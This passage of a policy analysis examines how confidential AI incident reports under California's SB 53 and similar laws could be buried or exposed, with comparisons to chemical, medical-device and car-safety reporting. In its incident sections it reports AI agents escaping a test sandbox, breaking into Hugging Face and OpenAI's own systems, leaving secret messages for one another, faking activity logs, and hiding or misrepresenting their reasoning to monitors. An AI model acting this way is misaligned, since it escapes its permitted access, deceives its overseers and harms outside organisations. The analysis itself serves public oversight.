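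*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but identifies several gaps. The bill covers only violations of federal law, so an engineer who reported a breach of California's SB 53 might not be protected. It also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models. This second gap could soon affect more people, because the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

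They also want to delete a phrase that protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. They worry that a company could defeat a whistleblower's claim by showing that it had responded, however weakly. The concern is reasonable, but the phrase could help expose buried reports because it doesn't specify whose failure it means. An employee who told a senator that the company had warned CAISI in July and that CAISI had done nothing could argue that CAISI's inaction was also a failure to respond. Congress could keep that meaning by protecting reports of the danger itself and, separately, reports of an agency's failure to act on it.

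### Agency staff

Staff at the agency that received a withheld report are the people most likely to know about it. An analyst at Cal OES can see when a report arrived, who opened it and what happened next, while an employee of the company may know only that the agency never followed up.

California protects state employees who report "improper governmental activity", which includes gross misconduct and incompetence as well as lawbreaking. A state analyst who knows about a withheld report can go to the State Auditor, who must keep the analyst's identity confidential, can open the files, and can publish findings without naming anyone. This may be the best existing route to a withheld report in California, because an insider who knows about the report can alert an office with the power to investigate.

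Federal employees can sometimes go to the press. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures to anyone about gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. The agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held that regulations could not remove the Act's protection.

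A CAISI employee who leaked a developer's report could still break the Trade Secrets Act. It would be safer to reveal only that the office received a serious warning in July and assigned nobody to it, since that concerns the government's conduct rather than the company's business. NSA employees don't have this option and must use special channels, such as the agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees.

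Speaking out is hard even with legal protection. If only three people may open a file, their managers can easily guess who talked. An analyst may also hope to work for one of the developers later, and none of these laws requires a company to hire a known whistleblower.

### What the press can add

In November 2026, more than two dozen people described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said that researchers had struggled to contain or control the models in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

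Internal-use risk summaries should discuss problems like these, so the article gave outsiders a rough idea of what they might contain. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Mills did not publish any company documents or report what the companies had told Cal OES. The misleading reasoning might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. But a legislator who read the article could ask Cal OES whether any summary described models that hid their reasoning, and what staff had done about it. A committee could then subpoena the summaries.

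Employees can influence Congress without leaking documents. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said a bipartisan group of senators was working on an AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned. Speaking out can be expensive, though. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

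### Which routes depend on an existing suspicion?

| Route | Who can start it | What they need to know first | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative subpoena | Usually a committee chair | Enough to persuade the majority to act | Party loyalty, executive privilege, delay |
| Audit or inspector general's review | Legislators, the auditor or the inspector general | Only that the agency receives such reports | Other priorities, dismissal of inspectors, national security limits |
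| Discovery in a lawsuit | Someone with a legal claim, usually for an injury | That an AI model probably caused the injury | Privilege, a protective order, a settlement |
| Lawsuit over inaction | In California, often any citizen; in federal court, someone with a personal injury | That the agency failed to act | *Heckler v. Chaney*, lack of a clear duty |
| Company employee | Anyone who saw the danger | The danger, though rarely what the agency did | Narrow legal protection, fear for a career |
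| Agency employee | Anyone who handled the file | Nothing more than the job reveals | Secrecy laws, easy identification |

A lawsuit over inaction works only for someone who already suspects that the agency ignored a warning. In theory, a committee can subpoena every report without suspecting anything, but chairs seldom confront an agency unless a scandal or a tip prompts them. Discovery can uncover a report that outsiders didn't know existed, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

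If no outsider suspects that a report has been buried, only a routine audit or an insider is likely to reveal it before it leads to harm. Only the audit can be arranged in advance, and none of the three state laws requires anyone to audit the agency that receives the reports.

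## What have the first AI incidents under these laws shown?

The first serious AI incident after SB 53 took effect became public because the victim noticed it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials say OpenAI did not have to report the incident to them. The state's attorney general investigated anyway and sued the company in November, accusing it of withholding information. The public evidence so far is therefore mostly about what a developer kept from a state, with very little on how states handle the reports they receive.

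### The breach and its disclosure

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the internet. They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in.

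Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

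Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If a company hasn't noticed its agents breaking into another company, the 15 days haven't started.

In late August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

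Mission Local reports that OpenAI voluntarily let the investigators in but limited what they could examine. They could look only at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore describes the agents' behaviour in detail but does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June.

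More incidents became public in September. Reuters connected OpenAI to the May takeover of the German wiki. OpenAI disclosed six further cases, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems.

### Why did California receive no report?

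At a joint hearing of two State Assembly committees on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

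The hack clearly falls outside most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because the agents injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. It could qualify only under the rule on models that deceive their developers.

The Act may not exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, although KQED says it expressly does. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The agents also faked their logs, which the test apparently didn't call for. A lawyer could have argued that the faked logs made the event reportable, and OpenAI could have answered that they didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

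Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. Cal OES's statement in September gave no sign that it had reconsidered.

Officials explained their view in public, so anyone can dispute it, but normally the developer decides in private whether an event meets the threshold. If it decides that the event doesn't, Cal OES never opens a file. An auditor of the agency's records would find nothing about the event, nor would a committee that subpoenaed every incident report, and Cal OES's yearly aggregated report would omit it. The company might mention the event in an internal-use risk summary if it thought the event affected its assessment of catastrophic risk. The public would know as little as if someone had suppressed a report.

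A narrow threshold could also help officials who were colluding with a developer. They could tell the company informally that they didn't consider an event reportable, and would then have no report to ignore. If questioned later, they could defend their advice as an honest reading of an unclear law, which it might be. There is no sign this happened with OpenAI.

According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, legislators weakened a provision on hacking so that companies have to report hacking only when it causes physical harm. New York's bill at the time covered incidents that merely risked serious harm. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the attack they have called for a stronger SB 53.

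The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This argument has weakened somewhat since July, because an AI attack on another company is now a demonstrated risk.

A better argument for a high threshold is that officials can read only so many reports. In a lawsuit discussed below, four advocacy groups cite press reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If companies had to report all of them, a small office might overlook an important one. Still, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law's general approach, write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Governor has since recommended wider reporting.

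### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

Attorneys general could act without a report under SB 53. By August 4, a group of 15 from other states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Members of Congress also asked the company for important records, with little success.

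California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which a court can enforce, unlike a letter from a member of Congress. His office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), adds that it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was obeying California law.

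Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His main factual claims are in the opening pages of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They are allegations, and no court has ruled on them:

- OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.
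- It answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents had escaped.
- Its agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

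According to press accounts, the public knew about 27 incidents. If both figures are right and cover the same kind of event, about two-thirds of the incidents were still secret. The attack on OpenAI's own systems is the kind of event that could easily stay secret, because it had no outside victim who might have noticed.

OpenAI disputes Bonta's account of its behaviour. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement to CNBC in which the company said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, and stronger safeguards. It also said that every major AI lab had found the same problem, that the lawsuit appeared to single it out, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's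 office. The quoted passages don't address the figure of 80 or the redactions.

The figure is hard to interpret because "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face, and 80 minor cases would be much less alarming than 80 break-ins. The accusation of stonewalling is also hard to judge from outside. Bonta sued about seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, and large companies often spend longer than that negotiating over which documents they must produce. But a company that wanted to be transparent could have given him a simple list of the incidents fairly quickly.

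Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and return money that people lost because of them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, but it would have been awkward for him to accuse OpenAI of failing to report an incident that Cal OES had publicly called unreportable.

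A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The incidents they list in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these seems to have injured anyone, so on Cal OES's reading of SB 53 the developers probably didn't have to report them either. If the case reaches discovery, the groups' lawyers could ask for the companies' internal records of such incidents. But private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which may be hard for an advocacy group to show.

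### Was there collusion?

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI colluded with California. Bonta investigated and sued the company even though its conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with him, and such dealings might make an official lenient. If OpenAI gave his office as little as it could, as he alleges, that is also evidence against collusion, because a company colluding with an investigator would have less to fear from him.

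Bonta's independence from the governor probably helped. If Cal OES had been the only office able to pursue the matter, the state's inquiry might have ended when Snow testified that the attack fell below the threshold. Instead, Bonta, who is elected separately, used his own powers and, by his account, got OpenAI to admit to dozens of incidents the public hadn't heard of.

But the case doesn't show how Cal OES would treat an alarming report, because the agency says it wasn't entitled to one. Bonta also knew what to ask about because Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced the attack before he opened his investigation. By then, journalists, legislators and 15 other attorneys general were watching too, which wouldn't happen with a confidential report.

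An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, according to KQED. KQED's account doesn't name the authorities, and it is unclear when OpenAI contacted them or how much it told them. They may have helped to contain the damage, or they may have filed the message and done nothing. This contact with officials is the closest the case comes to the problem of buried reports, and the public has almost no information about it.

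### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer's published safety report can also omit information that is in the full version. On October 20, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

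METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

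Monitoring is a weak point at other companies too. METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since publishing them could help someone get past its monitoring. But even honest redactions will tend to make a company look safer than it is, because the passages about failures are often the most dangerous to publish. This is only one review of one company's report, but readers of other redacted safety reports should probably expect the full versions to reflect somewhat worse on the company.

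Government officials, like the public, may not see the evidence of risk. SB 53 requires developers to submit only a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A developer could tell Cal OES that it had assessed the risk as low and leave out the kind of examples that worried METR. Officials who then did nothing would be neither negligent nor corrupt, because they would not have seen those examples.

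Anthropic deserves some credit for letting critics see material it was withholding from the public. METR was then able to publish its lower opinion of the monitoring without publishing the examples.

### What is known about filings and refusals?

Cal OES does not appear to have published any count of the incident reports or internal-use risk summaries it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She added that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the Legislature passed the law. Developers may therefore have filed no incident reports in California. In the EU, the Commission has confirmed at least one filing, OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

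There also appears to be no documented case of an agency refusing a public-records request for one of these reports, or of an AI regulator suppressing one. This is only weak evidence that agencies have behaved well. SB 53, the first of the state laws to take effect, has been in force for only eleven months, and developers may have filed almost no reports for agencies to suppress. Journalists who know about the exemption may not request the reports, and those who are refused may not write about it.

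A successfully buried report would leave no public trace. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that an agency has buried an AI report, and a 10% chance that any such case would become public within a year. If no case came to light in that year, that person should lower the estimate from 20% to about 18%. If buried reports instead had a 90% chance of becoming public within a year, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

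## What do other industries show about confidential safety reports?

Governments have handled confidential AI reports for less than a year, but regulators of planes, hospitals, chemicals and cars have handled similar reports for decades. Confidentiality has worked best when workers report their own mistakes to someone who won't punish them, and less well when companies report on their own products to a regulator. In three American cases, a regulator held warnings that most people couldn't see and was slow to act on them, and outsiders eventually exposed the problem.

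### The candour argument

Supporters of confidentiality argue that people report more, and more frankly, when only a few trusted readers will see what they write. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike. The nurse may keep quiet if a report could end up in court or in a newspaper, and a colleague may then make the same mistake. If the nurse can report it privately, the hospital can learn of the problem and change the labels.

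Denmark introduced confidential safety reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. Controllers had rarely reported letting planes fly too close together, because they risked punishment and journalists could request the reports. Parliament made reporting compulsory, gave controllers who reported immunity from penalties, and exempted the reports from the public-records law. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Flying had not become that much more dangerous, so controllers had evidently left many incidents unreported before the change.

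The law removed the threats of punishment and publicity at the same time, so the figures don't show which mattered more. An American system suggests that punishment did. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but can't discipline pilots. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed well over a million reports, knowing that strangers might read them. They seem to need anonymity and protection from penalties more than they need the contents to stay secret.

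It is harder to offer AI developers the same deal, because there are too few of them for anonymity to work well and SB 53 gives a developer no immunity for what it discloses in its report.

### Patient safety

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets hospitals send reports and analyses of their mistakes to Patient Safety Organizations, which study errors and advise on preventing them. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain this material, and anyone who discloses it can face a fine.

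In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization, and that 97% of those found it valuable. But the hospitals' opinions don't show that the Act made staff more candid or patients safer.

The same inspector general reported in 2012 that hospital staff had recorded only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, even in their hospitals' internal systems. The events dated from 2008, when the Act was barely in operation, so they are weak evidence of whether it works. But staff hadn't thought most of the unrecorded events needed reporting, and a promise of secrecy can't fix that. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer that decides an event isn't a critical safety incident files no report.

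Congress also left mandatory reports outside the 2005 Act. If a state requires hospitals to report operations on the wrong body part, a hospital can't make its report secret by sending a copy to a Patient Safety Organization. The Act protects the extra analysis that hospitals volunteer. Minnesota publishes a yearly count of serious events for each named hospital, and its hospitals still report hundreds a year. An AI law on this model would protect what a developer volunteered, but not the basic facts it had to report.

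### Cyber-threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. It protects companies from lawsuits over what they share, exempts the information from FOIA, and limits how regulators can use it. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, exchanges this information with companies and other agencies through its Automated Indicator Sharing system.

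Legal protection wasn't enough to make the system succeed. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of warnings shared through it fell by 93%, according to an inspector general's report quoted by The Record. The Act's protections hadn't changed, so something else must have caused the decline.

The inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. Most of the drop in warnings came from one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving data into the system. FedScoop reported that CISA gave the same explanation for part of the decline. The agency apparently needed to trust the system, rather than to be protected from lawsuits or public-records requests.

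In an earlier review, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the Department of Homeland Security, recommended getting participants to share more cyber threat information. Two years later, the office found limited progress in improving the quality of that information (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). The office's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that by September 2025 CISA was meeting the Act's requirements but hadn't decided what to do with the automated sharing system after the Act expired.

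These figures cover one government system, and companies also share warnings through industry groups and private contacts. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, a joint review by several inspectors general found that sharing under the Act was adequate overall, though barriers remained. The Act's protections may well have made some companies willing to share, but a company also needs a reason to do so, such as getting useful warnings back.

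### Does the argument apply to mandatory reports?

Companies can't lawfully withhold a mandatory report, so here the candour argument has to be about how frankly they write it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has relied on this argument. Carmakers must send it "early warning" data every quarter, including field reports, in which their employees or large customers describe a fault in a particular car. NHTSA keeps field reports confidential because its lawyers concluded that releasing them would probably harm carmakers' competitive position and make it harder for the government to get the information it needs, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Early Warning Reporting Class Determinations* (2014).

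That secrecy didn't make the reports frank. NHTSA staff told the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General that some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire" (*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, 2015). The public couldn't read these reports, so the manufacturers were presumably worried about NHTSA, which can order a recall. An AI developer that fears a lawsuit from the attorney general has the same reason to be vague, whoever else can read its report.

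One manufacturer failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims to NHTSA, which publishes that kind of data. The Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies the company as Honda. A supporter of secrecy could argue that Honda wanted to avoid publicity, but Honda blamed data-entry and coding errors. A recreational vehicle manufacturer sent NHTSA no early warning data for about ten years. NHTSA discovered this in 2004 and opened an investigation in 2014.

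NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it. Its defects office relied on what its director called the "honor system". A company is more likely to report that a fire occurred if it thinks an inspector may check the report against the company's records.

### Chemicals: the EPA's unpublished risk notices

American companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA guidance gives them 30 days to do so. Of the three cases, these notices are the most similar to AI incident reports because they are warnings from companies about their own products, often ones that aren't yet on sale.

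The EPA used to publish the notices in an online database, with confidential business information removed. It posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From the start of 2019 until November 2021 it posted one, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). The unpublished notices described cancer, brain damage and other harms, some of them from PFAS, a family of chemicals that persist in the environment.

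The law didn't oblige the EPA to post the notices, and it stopped posting them even though no secrecy rule required it to stop. The EPA (2022) later pointed out that anyone could still have requested copies from its document centre, but people first had to know that the notices existed.

The EPA's own scientists also had trouble using the notices, according to two who spoke anonymously to The Intercept. They said that nobody evaluated the notices and that staff had put them in an internal database that was hard to search. One called it "a black hole". The EPA denied this and said that staff promptly reviewed every notice.

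Later evidence mostly supports the scientists. In October 2025, the EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices that needed review and routing to the right staff, 920 of which it judged to be of high interest. The agency blamed the previous four years, mostly under President Biden, and credited the Trump administration with the solution, so its account of who was at fault is not neutral. But it had no obvious reason to invent a backlog. The EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a later filing, says that staff review all notices shortly after receipt, which may now be true.

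The figure of 1,240 notices came from EPA staff. In late January 2022, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, put it at about 1,300. In November, the EPA (2022) said that it had since published more than 3,300 notices from January 2019 to December 2021. The EPA now expects about 552 submissions a year, or roughly 1,650 in three years, so its higher figure may include follow-up notices and other related records.

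**How did the notices become public again?** After the scientists spoke to The Intercept, PEER filed a public-records request that built on the article, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. It asked for the notices and for records showing who had decided to stop posting them. The EPA didn't respond, and PEER sued on January 5, 2022, as it announced in *EPA Tunes Out Industry's Chemical Safety Alarms* (2022). The EPA began posting notices again on January 25. PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022) credits the lawsuit, and the timing supports that, although the EPA had told The Intercept it would try to fix the problem.

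If the notices had been AI incident reports in California, the EPA could have refused the request by citing the blanket exemption, though the scientists could still have talked to a reporter.

**Why did it happen?** The EPA says that one employee did the posting by hand and retired in December 2018, while colleagues were busy publishing information about new chemicals. The Intercept reported that the agency had moved some of the staff to an online tool that let companies track their applications. The EPA acknowledged giving the tool priority but denied moving money specifically from the posting work to the tool. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, suspected that the industry had lobbied for the change. No public document shows that it did, and the Biden administration did not fix the problem in its first year. The most likely explanation is that the agency neglected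 the posting while it put the companies' convenience first.

The backlog grew even after the EPA resumed posting the notices, so publishing them didn't make the agency read them. The EPA had also been slow before 2019. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent it 16 notices about GenX, a PFAS chemical that caused cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals. The EPA posted these notices in its public database, which allowed a reporter to find them, but when The Intercept reported on them in 2016, it found no public warning based on them. In October 2021, the EPA published a toxicity assessment that relied largely on DuPont's notices. By then, GenX had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

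### Medical devices: the FDA's hidden database

Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for safety problems. From 1997, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in spreadsheets instead, usually every quarter, and it didn't publish the spreadsheets. Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 of these exemptions.

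The often-quoted figure of 1.1 million hidden incidents, from KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, covers only 2016 to early 2019. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* page gives a total of more than six million records for 1999 to April 2019, some of which update earlier ones. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents after removing duplicates.

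The program began as a way to save work. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped design it, told KFF Health News that about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Summaries would let them spot new problems and sudden increases faster. This is a good reason to accept summary spreadsheets, but it doesn't explain why the FDA kept them from the public. The FDA says their format didn't work with MAUDE, but in June 2019 it put the files on its website for download, which it could presumably have done years earlier.

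Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, show the effect. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw one lock up during an operation and searched MAUDE for similar cases but found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database. From 2011 to 2018 the FDA received about 56,000 unpublished reports on staplers and staples, more than half of the total, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

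Throughout those years the FDA kept staplers in its lowest-risk class, alongside tongue depressors. In March 2019, soon after the first KFF Health News story, the agency wrote to doctors about staplers and announced a meeting of outside experts, who recommended a higher class. The FDA made the change in 2021. Its public database already contained hundreds of stapler deaths, so it had reason to look closely at the rest of its data. But the hidden reports don't prove that it should have acted sooner, because a report doesn't establish that the device was at fault, and the number of reports doesn't show how often staplers fail.

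The partial data may have misled doctors more than an empty database would have. A surgeon who found 84 reports in MAUDE had no reason to suspect that there were 10,000 more. Under a related exemption, a maker of pelvic mesh could file one public injury report with a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries attached, so anyone counting reports would have counted all of those injuries as one. A state's aggregated report on AI could mislead legislators in the same way if it counted a long series of escapes by one model as a single incident.

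Journalists exposed the program in stages. In 2016 the Minneapolis Star Tribune reported that Medtronic had used summary reports for problems with a bone-growth product. In 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists showed that breast-implant makers had also used them for thousands of apparent injuries, as its *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* recounts. KFF Health News then pieced together the wider program from passing references in public records and months of questions. It also made public-records requests, one of which had an estimated wait of 22 months.

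Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the program. If a legislator had asked him whether the agency held unpublished injury reports, he might have given an honest but wrong answer.

The program started because of workload. Its secrecy did more damage than secrecy did in the chemical case, because doctors could have used the information immediately. Manufacturers also benefited. A former device-company manager told KFF Health News that sales staff could show doctors only the public reports. The consortium says the industry championed the program, but Kessler says he proposed it to manufacturers himself. Nobody has shown that regulators and manufacturers had an understanding to hide dangers.

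The FDA's checks on the program were weak too. Manufacturers weren't supposed to report deaths through it, except for certain cases involving heart valves. KFF Health News found 59 deaths reported in violation of this rule, and later filings appeared to revise the reports for only eight of them. The FDA said its standard practice was to follow up with the manufacturer.

The FDA ended the program in June 2019. It still accepts summaries of some malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries. It publishes these summaries in MAUDE, along with whatever it can release from its reporting exemptions.

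### Cars: General Motors' ignition switches

In some cars that General Motors (GM) built from 2003, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key, which shut off the engine and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

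NHTSA should have been well placed to catch this. It had missed a deadly fault in Firestone tires in the 1990s partly because manufacturers told it too little, so in 2000 Congress had it collect early warning data. NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) made some categories of this data secret, namely field reports and the numbers of complaints and warranty claims that manufacturers receive. Like SB 53, the rule didn't require officials to examine each document. NHTSA justified the rule partly by competitive harm, the test that the Supreme Court later dropped in *Argus Leader*. GM supported the rule. The rule left data on deaths and injuries public, and NHTSA also published drivers' complaints to the agency on its website.

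From 2003 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. NHTSA also received 9,266 complaints from drivers. Most of these probably concerned other faults. But in March 2005 a GM employee described how a knee could shut off the engine, and in June a driver explained the same thing in a letter to NHTSA.

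In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash found five complaints on NHTSA's website about ignition switches turning off, and concluded that this had probably stopped the air bags from inflating. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA that June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags.

That November, a NHTSA panel decided not to investigate the air bags and didn't write down why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unfastened seat belts and the cars leaving the road. One investigator had also found that the rate of complaints was similar to that for comparable cars. So the decision was at least partly an honest judgment, though a mistaken one. The panel asked for an employee to keep watching the problem, but that employee left in 2008 and nobody took over.

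The auditors blamed poor training, weak analysis and too much work. One person screened about 330 complaints a day, and employees assigned to air bags had no training in them. From 2012, GM sent many of its reports in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software couldn't read, and staff didn't notice until after the recall. The auditors found no sign of corruption, but they found that officials preferred cases likely to end in a recall. One manager worried that too many unsuccessful investigations would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers.

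A lawsuit exposed the defect. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her car lost power, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. GM had also hidden information from NHTSA, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to resolve criminal charges over the concealment.

NHTSA had the answer in its own files and missed it, so secrecy wasn't the main cause. But the trooper identified the fault in 2007 from five public complaints, and an outsider with access to the GM employee's field report might have identified it in 2005.

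### Redactions in automated-driving crash reports

NHTSA has been more open about automated driving. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver-assistance systems, and it publishes the reports as a data file. A company can ask the agency to withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. In 2025 Tesla still routinely withheld all three, while Waymo, its main rival in driverless taxis, generally let the public read its descriptions.

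Tesla's redactions make it hard to judge whether its software caused a crash, and Waymo's disclosures weaken the claim that descriptions have to stay secret for competitive reasons. But even with Tesla's redactions, anyone can see that a crash happened, in which month and city, and how badly it hurt people, so a reporter can ask NHTSA what it did about that crash. California publishes none of these basic facts about an AI incident, so no reporter could ask the equivalent question.

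### How closely does AI reporting resemble these cases?

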